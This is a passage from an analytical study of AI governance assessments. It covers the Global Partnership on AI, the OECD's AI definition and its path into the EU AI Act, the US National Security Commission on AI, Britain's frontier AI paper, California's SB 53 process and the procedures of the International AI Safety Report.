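The United States was the only G7 government that refused to join. Simonite (2020) quoted Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, a WIRED article. Parker feared that the group could be "too heavy-handed". She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, whose AI principles the United States had endorsed and did not find too restrictive. American officials were objecting to what the panel might lead to, since it had not written an assessment that they could have considered weak or unfair.

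The United States joined the group in May 2020, after a year of negotiations over its scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press (*US Joins International AI Panel*) that the United States had worked hard to make clear that the group would not set standards or make policy. He also wanted democracies to agree on principles to counter China. On 15 June 2020, 14 countries and the European Union launched the group as the Global Partnership on AI.

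The fullest account of this history is Andrew Wyckoff's essay for Brookings, *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), but it needs some checking. Wyckoff was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation from 2009 to 2023, and his Brookings profile credits him with overseeing the creation of the OECD's working party on AI. He argues in the essay that the Partnership was right to merge with the OECD's AI work. He also dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early. Canada's was in 2018, as the Canadian government's announcement confirms, and France's was in 2019.

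Wyckoff says the name changed because the United States joined and the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But G7 leaders were already using the new name at the Biarritz summit in August 2019, nine months before the United States joined. Canada and France may have changed the name in the hope of persuading the United States to join, in which case Wyckoff would still be right about the motive.

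The Partnership kept some of the IPCC's language. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022) commit it to assessing information "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", a phrase from the IPCC's governing principles. They also mention options for "adaptation and mitigation", the standard responses to climate change, though these terms fit software awkwardly.

### Who controlled the work

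According to Wyckoff, the Partnership had trouble with its structure, budget and mission. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. Although the OECD hosted the secretariat, they set up expert centres in Montreal and Paris to support the working groups. The Montreal centre handled responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre handled the future of work and innovation. Wyckoff reports that other members felt little ownership because they saw the two founders as being in control, which is a failure of legitimacy in the framework's terms.

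The formal rules gave the founders no such control. Under the 2022 terms, a council of all members had final authority, appointed the experts and approved their projects, usually by a two-thirds majority. A steering committee of six government representatives and six experts drew up the work plan. But the centres had the staff, and Canada and France paid for them, so a member government could reasonably feel that it was voting on other people's projects.

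Another insider, Joanna Bryson, also thought the process unfair. Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology whom Germany nominated as one of the first experts. In *Going Nuclear?*, she and David Backovsky complain that the steering committee chose projects "entirely opaquely" and that a few people received a disproportionate share of the money and the speaking slots, but they do not single out Canada and France.

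None of this proves that the Partnership fell below any government's threshold for legitimacy. Membership grew from 15 to 29 in four years, which Wyckoff himself calls its most demonstrable success. Joining required little of governments, so the growth is weak evidence that they respected the work, but governments that thought the process was rigged would probably have stayed away.

### Money

The budget problem came partly from the structure. Wyckoff points out that governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's research centre, but can more easily fund an international organisation. The founders had also told prospective members to expect minimal, voluntary or in-kind contributions. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff changes.

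By November 2022 the terms required members to fund the secretariat in equal shares unless the council made an exception. The Partnership's June 2024 concept note on its future lists the existing contribution as €54,000. If all 29 members had paid that much, the secretariat would have had about €1.6 million a year. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The centres were funded separately, including through a Canadian pledge of up to C$15 million over five years, but this funding made the Partnership more dependent on its founders.

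Funding is not one of the three attributes, but a lack of it can lower all of them, because an organisation that keeps losing staff cannot maintain the long conversations with officials that boundary work requires. The remedy is more money, which redesigning the process would not have supplied.

### An assessment body that could not discuss policy

Wyckoff thinks the dispute over the mission did the most damage. Experts joined expecting to recommend policies. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted that policy should be made by officials with formal mandates, in places such as the OECD and the European Commission. These governments wanted the experts to supply practical tools for carrying policy out.

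The 2022 terms reflect the governments' view. They direct the Partnership towards applying AI and implementing agreed principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Backovsky and Bryson trace this sentence to a demand by the Trump administration, and add that for at least three years the steering committee read it as barring experts from even studying AI governance. The terms did not require so strict a reading, since they also allow working groups to make practical recommendations and call for projects to help inform members' policymaking.

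The experts were also cut off from the people they were meant to help. Bryson recalls that most had no contact with the governments that had nominated them, and that they sat in the audience at the first two annual meetings. For the rest of the year they had to think up their own projects. The first mandate had promised assessments at members' request, but now scientists were choosing topics and hoping that some government would care. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lost its readers in a similar way.

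Wyckoff favours the OECD, while Backovsky and Bryson want a strong international authority modelled partly on the nuclear inspectorate. They still agree about the gap between experts and governments, which makes the diagnosis of low salience fairly convincing. But low salience does not explain much by itself, because it was deliberate. Some of the most powerful members did not want an independent body advising them on AI policy, and they designed the Partnership accordingly.

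The Partnership had plenty of eminent scientists. Its responsible AI group alone had 64 experts from 25 countries, including Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, who went on to chair the Safety Report. If governments later paid more attention to Bengio's report than to the Partnership's, his reputation cannot be the whole reason.

### What the Partnership's reports changed

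The experts reviewed their own record in the 2022 *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*. They defined a project's impact as what it had delivered and how it contributed to the Partnership's priorities and to the UN's development goals. A project could therefore score well on impact even if no government had used it.

The report on AI and climate change has one of the better claims to having influenced policy. It set out a plan for governments to use AI against climate change, and the experts followed it with guidance for the electricity sector and a joint report with the OECD on the environmental effects of computing. They record that several member countries had promised money for further projects and that Britain had provided "significant funding" for a catalogue of data useful for reaching net zero. Funding decisions are traceable, so the report might earn the top grade,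 although the evidence is the experts' own account and Britain was funding more of the Partnership's work.

Another project proposed a way for social media companies to study whether their recommendation systems push users towards terrorist and extremist content, without exposing personal data or trade secrets. The experts took the idea to the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and companies against such content, and report that they successfully pressed for pilot studies. If their account is right, the project at least changed the agenda. The project on small businesses built an online portal to help firms adopt AI, which France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested. Governments did use this work, but it was a tool rather than an assessment.

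The same social media group may have had more influence in 2023, when it argued that companies should not release generative models to the public without a means of detecting their output. The EU AI Act, which became law the following year, requires providers to mark such output so that machines can detect it. But many others were calling for watermarks at the time, so only evidence from the drafting could show that legislators got the idea from the Partnership.

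The experts themselves were not satisfied. In 2022, after two years of work, their main request was for a closer relationship with governments, the intended users of that work. They suggested that each government start by adopting one of the next year's projects.

### The merger

The Partnership had to decide its future when the agreement under which the OECD hosted its secretariat expired in December 2023 and negotiations over a new one failed. Members extended the agreement by six months, and 18 of them formed a working group, which proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging the Partnership with the OECD's AI programme. Members chose the merger in March 2024. The executive council approved the final text on 26 June, four days before the extension ended, and gave ministers two days to object. The OECD (2024) announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi in early July.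 The merged body kept the Partnership's name and began with 44 members.

The merger addresses the troubles Wyckoff lists. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat, and members outside the OECD pay an annual fee, initially proposed at €20,000. Experts can reach officials because the chairs of their working groups attend the plenary, where governments meet at least twice a year. The centres in Montreal and Paris, with a newer one in Tokyo, keep a seat on the steering group but no longer direct the substantive work.

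The concept note also shows a new worry about legitimacy. Six of the 44 members, including India and Brazil, did not belong to the OECD and might well have feared being treated as outsiders. The note says repeatedly that all members will be on an "equal footing". After one member asked for further assurances on this and on control of the budget, the secretariat added them.

These gains may come with a loss of credibility. Governments in the plenary must now approve a report by consensus before the Partnership can publish it under its own name, so a single member can hold it up. This power covers the whole report, whereas the IPCC's governments have it only over the summary. Under the merger, experts can still publish independently under an "affiliated brand" after members have had three weeks to comment, but they get no money for it from the common budget. This arrangement separates experts'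 views from government endorsements, but it also gives the experts' most independent work the least official weight.

Few people regarded the merged body as the panel that Trudeau and Macron had imagined. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's own website in the autumn of 2024, stated that "there is no IPCC for AI". It listed the merger as one of several promising moves, along with the first Safety Report and plans for a UN panel.

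### Instruments and syntheses

The OECD's record looks much better than the Partnership's, but much of it consists of instruments, which governments can adopt or apply directly, such as a set of principles, a legal definition or a reporting form. A synthesis instead gathers evidence and reports what it shows, for example about how AI might help criminals. A synthesis has influence only if it changes what somebody believes or pays attention to, while an instrument can have influence without doing this.

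The AI Principles of May 2019 are an instrument that sets out values for trustworthy AI and recommendations for governments. The OECD describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles based on them. The Partnership then made acceptance of the OECD principles a condition of membership and copied them word for word into an annex to its terms. The principles have thus had a very strong influence on policy, but in the form of other statements of principle, which governments can sign without changing much else.

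### From the OECD's definition to the EU AI Act

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more influence, because a definition in a law determines who has to obey it. The OECD adopted the definition with the Principles in 2019 and revised it in November 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had defined AI as software made with techniques listed in an annex. The legislators dropped the list and moved their wording closer to the OECD's.

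| Element | OECD, 2019 | European Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Infers outputs from input | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
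| Outputs named | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Adapts after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary in this | Systems "may" do this |

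The OECD's 2023 definition and the Act share 29 consecutive words, from the mention of objectives to the mention of environments. They differ mainly in where they put autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD covers these in a separate sentence about how systems vary, while the Act includes them in the definition itself. Under the Act, a system "may" be adaptive, so one that never changes after its release can still be covered.

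The EU and the OECD influenced each other's definitions of AI, although it may look as if the EU simply copied the OECD. The European Parliament was using "explicit or implicit" and "physical or virtual" five months before the OECD adopted those words. The EU's member states had put the verb "infers" into their draft in December 2022. The EU also had a seat on the bureau of the OECD's working party on AI. European drafts probably shaped the OECD's revision, which then gave the EU wording that the United States, Japan and others had also accepted. Without the OECD, the Act's definition would probably have been fairly similar, but shared by fewer allies.

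The Act's preamble lists legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance among the legislators' reasons for staying close to the work of international organisations. These reasons all concern coordination. A company that sells software in thirty countries would like them all to define "AI system" the same way, and a government has reason to adopt the common definition even if it thinks another is slightly better.

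Other lawmakers also used wording close to the OECD's definition of AI. The US National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed around the start of 2021, follows the 2019 definition almost word for word. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI reproduces the 2023 version almost unchanged, and its explanatory report acknowledges the source. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 with definitions close to the 2023 version.

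The three attributes fit this case but explain little of it. The OECD's definition of AI was salient because governments have to define AI in order to regulate it. Governments had negotiated the definition themselves, which helped its legitimacy. Credibility mattered less than it would for a finding, because a definition cannot be false, though it can be clumsy or too broad. Once a few large jurisdictions had adopted the OECD's wording, others had a reason to adopt it too, regardless of their opinion of the OECD.

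### Classification and incidents

The OECD's 2022 classification scheme describes an AI system along five dimensions: the people and environment it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model, and its task. Wyckoff credits the scheme with underpinning frameworks for managing risk. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, is good evidence for this because it adapts the OECD's scheme with attribution. The framework is voluntary for American companies, so the scheme shaped an official text without binding anyone.

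The OECD provides both evidence about AI incidents and instruments for defining and reporting them. The evidence comes from a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards worldwide, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. The instruments are a set of agreed terms, published in 2024, and a common reporting format, published in February 2025. In September 2025, the European Commission consulted on its guidance for reporting serious incidents under the AI Act and mentioned alignment with both the monitor and the common format as an aim. Regulators again wanted something ready-made that others would also use.

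### The OECD's reports on risk

The OECD's syntheses are the proper comparison for the Safety Report, and at least one of them affected policy. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima asked their ministers to start a process on generative AI in cooperation with the OECD and the Partnership. By early September the OECD had delivered *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative AI*, a report on the technology's opportunities and risks. The G7 then agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, and it lists the OECD's report as one of the four parts of the resulting policy framework.

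This is a documented change of agenda or framing, and the framework explains it well. The G7 had requested the report, had a decision to make by the end of the year, and received the report in time. The Partnership had the same opportunity but no comparable way of turning a request from governments into a quick report. However, the OECD based much of its account of risks on a questionnaire to the G7 governments, whose main worries included disinformation, copyright and privacy. Governments could easily accept findings they had supplied themselves, and the report may have organised their views more than it changed them.

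The OECD's *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, published in November 2024, is closer in subject to the Safety Report. An expert group on the future of AI helped identify ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud, concentration of power, and accidents in critical systems. The experts' proposals include clearer rules on liability and "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. The Safety Report, by contrast, describes evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

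How much governments used the November 2024 report is unclear, because a synthesis has no distinctive wording to match against a statute. But its circumstances were less favourable than those of the 2023 report. No group of governments had asked for it to settle a particular question by a particular date. Two months later, the first full Safety Report came out in time for an international summit in Paris, where participants were expecting it.

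The OECD has since continued to publish on risk, mostly in forms that are part evidence and part policy instrument. In February 2025 it opened a reporting scheme in which AI developers describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct, and in September it published an analysis of the first 20 organisations' answers. Because the companies describe their own practices, the answers are better evidence of what firms are willing to say than of how safe their systems are. Early in 2026 the OECD published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030*, with scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerating progress, and the 2026 edition of the Safety Report uses them. The UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 also refers to several OECD resources, including the incident monitor.

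Such borrowing makes it harder to attribute policy influence to a single assessment. If a minister acts on a borrowed scenario she read in the Safety Report, some of the credit belongs to the OECD. The organisations also share people, as Bengio's time in the Partnership shows.

The claim that the Safety Report influenced policy more than its predecessors did is therefore plausible for the Partnership, whose documented successes are small and mostly self-reported, but false for the OECD's work as a whole. Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic have copied the OECD's definition of AI into law, and no synthesis of evidence is likely to match that reach. Negotiators had settled the definition in the AI Act before the first Safety Report appeared in May 2024. The claim may still hold for syntheses of risk alone, but there the Safety Report has to be compared with the OECD's 2023 report for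 the G7, which was shorter, less scientific and directly tied to a decision.

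## National and state assessments: three cases from the United States and Britain

The OECD and the Partnership had to satisfy dozens of governments. If the framework is right, experts who work for a single government should have an easier task. Whoever commissions them has a decision to make, which makes their work salient. Only one audience has to think the process is fair, and that audience often chose the experts. They can also recommend policies, which the Partnership's members mostly did not want its experts to do. Two American assessments of this kind, one federal and one from California, clearly influenced legislation, but a British one mostly did not.

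### The US National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defence authorisation act for 2019. Senior members of both parties on six congressional committees appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the administration appointed the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle (The Batch, *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021).

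The commissioners approved their final report unanimously on 1 March 2021. Its 16 chapters and appendices run to about 750 pages and include "Blueprints for Action", which list what particular departments and agencies should do. The commissioners wanted the government to recruit and train more AI specialists, cooperate with allies under American leadership, and use AI routinely in military operations and intelligence work. They accepted fully autonomous weapons, provided that commanders authorise their use and follow international law.

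Much of the commission's documented influence came before this report existed. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains that the commissioners decided to publish recommendations every quarter because Congress was about to write that year's defence and budget bills, and holding their ideas back for a year would not serve the national interest. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told The Batch that lawmakers put 19 of the recommendations into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. Congress completed that act two months before the final report came out. The provisions ranged from testing recruits' aptitude for computational thinking to funding AI research outside defence.

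The following year's act also drew on the commission. Defense Daily reported in *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* that Democrat Jim Langevin and Republican Elise Stefanik had added nearly a dozen amendments to the House committee's version, all direct recommendations from the commission. President Biden signed the final act on 27 December 2021. The advocacy group With Honor counted seven of the commission's priorities among the provisions it had worked on, so the act included at least seven.

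The people who supplied these counts had an interest in high numbers, and the counts weight a test for recruits the same as a research budget. The commission still gets the highest grade for policy traction, because legislators turned specific recommendations into clauses.

The order of events supports the Harvard team's view that the process matters more than the report. It also suggests an explanation outside the three attributes, which is that Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* counts the 2022 act as the 61st in a row. Legislators who liked a recommendation therefore always had a bill to attach it to. A commission on AI in schools could be just as relevant, sound and fair, and still wait years for a suitable bill. Timing is part of salience, and the commissioners did publish early, but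 this helped only because Congress was certain to pass the bill.

Some critics of the commission told reporters that its adversarial stance could drive an arms race, and others that close relations between the military and technology companies could encourage conflict. The privacy group EPIC had urged the commissioners to propose legal limits on the use of AI. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) credits them with proposing risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force on legal restrictions, but criticizes them for proposing no substantive limits themselves. The task force partly addresses this criticism, since it would at least consider such limits, and the commission's emphasis on allies and international law partly addresses the charge of militarism.

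None of this seems to have hurt the commission in Congress. Committee leaders had chosen most of the commissioners, so they had little reason to think the process unfair. EPIC, which had no vote on the defence bill, had more reason to think it unfair.

### Britain's frontier AI paper

The British government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* in October 2023, about a week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The discussion paper was meant to inform the talks. It defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day.

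The paper names no authors. Eight outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commented on it, but according to an opening note, the paper represents neither their views nor government policy. The Government Office for Science wrote an annex on future risks. GO-Science (2023) drew on more than 50 experts between April and September, and thanked them for working "often with unreasonable deadlines".

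The paper describes what the models could do, how they might improve, and what might go wrong. The risks range from fake images that undermine trust in information to a permanent loss of control over advanced AI, a risk the writers call "hypothetical and hotly disputed". They recommend no laws, and the subtitle refers only to "the need for further research into AI risk".

No law can easily be traced to the paper. Its one apparent trace is in the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley, which defines frontier AI in nearly the same words. This match does not show that the paper influenced anybody, because British officials had picked a definition for the summit and used it both in their papers and in the declaration they were negotiating. GO-Science calls the wording "the government's chosen definition".

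The paper also deserves little credit for the summit's decision to commission the Safety Report. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October that he would propose an international panel to write such a report, before other governments had had much time to read the British paper. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) fairly described the summit papers as "informative preparatory papers". They gave delegates a common briefing and may have shaped how some of them discussed AI, but the evidence supports only the lowest grade of traction.

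The paper was salient to the hosts, who needed something for delegates to discuss. Its credibility was reasonable, given the reviewers and the careful treatment of disputed risks, though the haste and the missing names weakened it. Its main problem was legitimacy, because the intended readers were mostly foreign officials and a single government had chosen the subject, the definition and the reviewers. By calling it a discussion paper, the British government avoided asking anyone else to endorse it. The government then sought an international report, which suggests that it understood the problem.

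Most of the public criticism concerned the summit rather than the paper. Just before the meeting, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter to Sunak that the organisers had marginalised the people most affected by AI and concentrated on remote dangers. The paper is less open to this objection because it also covers bias, disinformation and job losses, although a few pages on these harms are no substitute for inviting the people who suffer from them.

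### A veto and a commission in California

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire independent auditors, with heavy penalties for violations. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill ignored how people would use a system. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

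Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill and denied that it lacked an empirical basis. A shortage of evidence may not have been the main reason for the veto. Tech Policy Press reports in *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* that Nancy Pelosi and other federal politicians from California had echoed the industry's fears for innovation.

Newsom asked three people to supply the missing analysis: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June, with Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer as lead writers.

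*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends principles for legislation but takes no position on any bill. It calls for developers to disclose how they obtain data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release, and for more information about how people use the models after release. Developers were disclosing little of this. In a 2024 index of 14 companies, the average score was 31% for openness about reducing risks and 15% for openness about effects after release.

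They argue that disclosure is not enough on its own, because developers do not fully understand their own models and have an interest in how others see them. They cite the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public. Outsiders should therefore be able to evaluate models without fear of legal action, and employees should be able to report dangers without losing their jobs. The state should also collect reports of accidents and near misses, as aviation authorities do. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and the list of reportable harms would be short at first.

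Few of these ideas were new. Bommasani and colleagues relied on the Safety Report for the state of the science and updated it with safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They cited the OECD's incident monitor as a model for reaching a wide audience. They also drew on their own work. Bommasani had led the research for the transparency index, and some of the writers had already recommended incident reporting as members of a federal advisory committee. Newsom's choice of experts therefore partly determined the proposals he received.

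### From the report to SB 53

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. The version the state senate passed on 28 May protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Amendments in the Assembly later added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. MultiState, in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, dates the first of these amendments to July, a month after the final report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

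The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with a list of findings. One commends the working group's "sound principles", and several others repeat the report's principles almost word for word. Where Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "adverse event reporting systems" allow monitoring after release, the legislators wrote "incident reporting systems" and kept the rest. A more telling change was to drop third-party evaluations from the report's list of key instruments, which also included whistleblower protections and public information sharing.

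Findings impose no duties on anybody, so the binding provisions are a better test.

| Subject | California report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose risks and what developers do about them | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model |
| Outside evaluation | Essential, with legal protection for independent researchers | Developers disclose how far they use outside evaluators; no audits and no protection for researchers |
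| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangers that break no law | Covers serious dangers to the public, but only for employees who work on critical risks |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Compulsory for developers within 15 days, open to the public, four kinds of incident |
| Who must comply | Avoid generic tests of company size; do not use computing power alone | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |

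The provisions on incidents follow the report closely. For an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the legislators added a 24-hour deadline.

A less conspicuous clause is even better evidence that the drafters used the report, because it contains a list they are unlikely to have found elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues suggest three practical considerations for choosing a threshold: how early a developer can know that it applies, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to consider the same three, in the same order, when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

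Legislators ignored the working group's report where it conflicted with political bargains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, although the committee's staff noted that the audits matched the working group's emphasis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

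### What California might have done anyway

SB 53 clearly took wording from the report, but the report's effect on the bill's substance is less certain. SB 1047 had included published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster before the working group existed. The same senator wrote both bills and would probably have tried again without the report.

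The main change in the second bill was a retreat from requiring precautions to requiring disclosure. This fits the report's emphasis on transparency, but also what the industry was willing to accept. The US Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws mattered too. The moratorium could have made the state bill pointless, and Wiener's amendments followed within days of the vote.

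The report's main effect was probably on what Newsom could sign. He had rejected one bill for lacking an empirical basis, so he needed an empirical basis to accept the next. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the law as building on the report and quoted Li, Cuéllar and Chayes in its favour. A governor who needs a report before he can act is influenced by it, though perhaps not by its findings. This is true even if, as a cynic might conclude, he used the experts first to delay and then to justify a compromise.

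Unlike most of the environmental cases, the California case also includes a record of what interested parties thought of the assessment before the final decision. The Assembly committee's analysis, written while the bill was pending, quotes letters from both sides. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. Three business associations opposed the bill unless it was amended to be "better aligned" with the report, and they quoted the report's warnings against judging developers by size and against disclosing specific vulnerabilities. Neither side attacked the report's science or its authors. The report worked as a boundary object, since people who disagreed about the law could all use it. This is fairly good evidence that both sides found the report credible and legitimate, although they knew that Newsom would make the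 final decision and had reason to be polite about his experts.

The group's makeup gave grounds for complaint. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Li among the bill's critics, so the governor had asked an opponent of the bill to help decide what should replace it. All 23 contributors named in the report held posts at Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment, the institutions of its three leaders. The leaders could point to 24 outside reviewers, including Bengio, and to more than 60 public comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and campaigning organisations. The report's content is a better defence, because the group went further on outside evaluation than the legislature was prepared to go.

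Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco and oil companies was unfair, because AI developers already publish safety documents voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues answered that they were not claiming that AI companies had the same motives, and that it was too early to know whether the companies would keep their promises.

### Why this work travels badly

Like Congress and Newsom, the British government had a pressing need when it commissioned its paper. But Congress and Newsom each wanted advice on decisions they would make themselves, while the British government commissioned a paper mainly for other governments to read, so it gained little from having chosen the experts. A single audience is therefore an advantage only when the same body commissions the work, judges it and acts on it.

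An assessment that fits one government so closely is less useful to others. Inside Defense observed that the US commissioners approached most of their findings through competition with China. This made the work more salient in Washington, but an official in Beijing could hardly regard it as fair. An official in an allied country might agree with the analysis but have no use for blueprints addressed to American departments. Similarly, Bommasani and colleagues discuss how far the US Constitution lets a state such as California compel companies to disclose information, an important question there but irrelevant to a government like Kenya's.

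Legislation spreads more easily than the assessment behind it. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had passed its own bill on frontier models, the RAISE Act, a few days before the California report was final. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework. New York had the same reason to match California's rules as other governments had to adopt the OECD's definition of AI.

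Evidence can also cross borders if a body with wider membership gathers it. Bommasani and colleagues had to satisfy only one governor and had many of the world's leading AI researchers nearby, yet they took their account of AI's capabilities and risks from an international report. They said they used it because it was a high-quality effort to establish expert consensus and because it recorded where the experts disagreed.

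## How the International AI Safety Report was made

The report that Bommasani and colleagues relied on originated at the Bletchley summit. On 2 November 2023, the countries present agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. It is hard for a report to be international, independent and inclusive at once. Governments are more likely to see a report as international if they have a say in it, but the scientists are more independent if governments have none. Making it inclusive means consulting more people, which takes time.

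In the blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) names the IPCC as the report's inspiration. But the organisers left out the IPCC's best-known feature, line-by-line government approval of a summary.

### Five publications in under two years

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the first rules, scheduled two versions of one report for the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The interim version came out in May, in time for a summit in Seoul. The full version was delayed until 29 January 2025, shortly before the summit in Paris. Two shorter Key Updates followed that autumn, and a second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India.

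| Publication | Experts | Named writers, with leads | Advisory panel nominated by | Main outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 17 | 30 countries, EU, UN | 5 British organisations |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 19 civil society bodies, 14 companies |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | No total given | 18 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 5 individuals |
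| Second Key Update, November 2025 | No total given | 13 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 3 individuals |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 33 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 30 civil society bodies, 18 companies, about 70 individuals |

Other sources give slightly different totals. The UK government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* credits 100 experts, but the report itself counts 96. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) mentions nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct but easy to misread, since the report gives the number of nations as 29. The missing nation is the United States, which declined to back that edition. No further edition or Key Update had appeared by early December 2026.

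### The chair and the panel

Under the 2024 rules, Bengio makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and wording. The panel of government nominees meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio and his staff seek consensus among the members, and if they fail, he decides. A member who still disagrees can have the objection printed in the report. The panel does not approve anything, and the later publications describe its contribution as "technical feedback only".

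Governments comment and scientists decide, an arrangement similar to the version that did best in the invented example of the two ministries. It protects credibility, because no government can strike out a finding it dislikes. But it risks legitimacy, because without IPCC-style approval, a government that only sent an adviser to some meetings can say the conclusions are Bengio's.

The panel was meant to reduce this risk. Its members came from every UN regional group, including China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and Bengio credits them with helping to shape the interim report's scope. According to a July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, members will also "share and promote" the findings in their own countries. More than half of the national members on that list worked for governments or advised them. France, for example, had nominated its national coordinator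 for AI. Each government therefore had somebody who had argued over drafts, which the Harvard team considered more important than the printed report. But it was usually only one person, who might not have much influence with the minister.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) made the best-informed criticism of these arrangements in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but objected that only a few dozen countries had taken part, most of them rich, and that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally and given the chair full editorial control. Two of these critics also worked on the reports. Kwan Yee Ng had helped to write the interim report, and Claire Dennis is listed among the staff of the next edition.

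The UK government later described the procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". This does not quite contradict the criticism, because the government announced the panel's members and the procedures on the same day, so the members probably had little influence on the first version. But the procedures called for a review before any further reports, and the panel may have agreed to them then.

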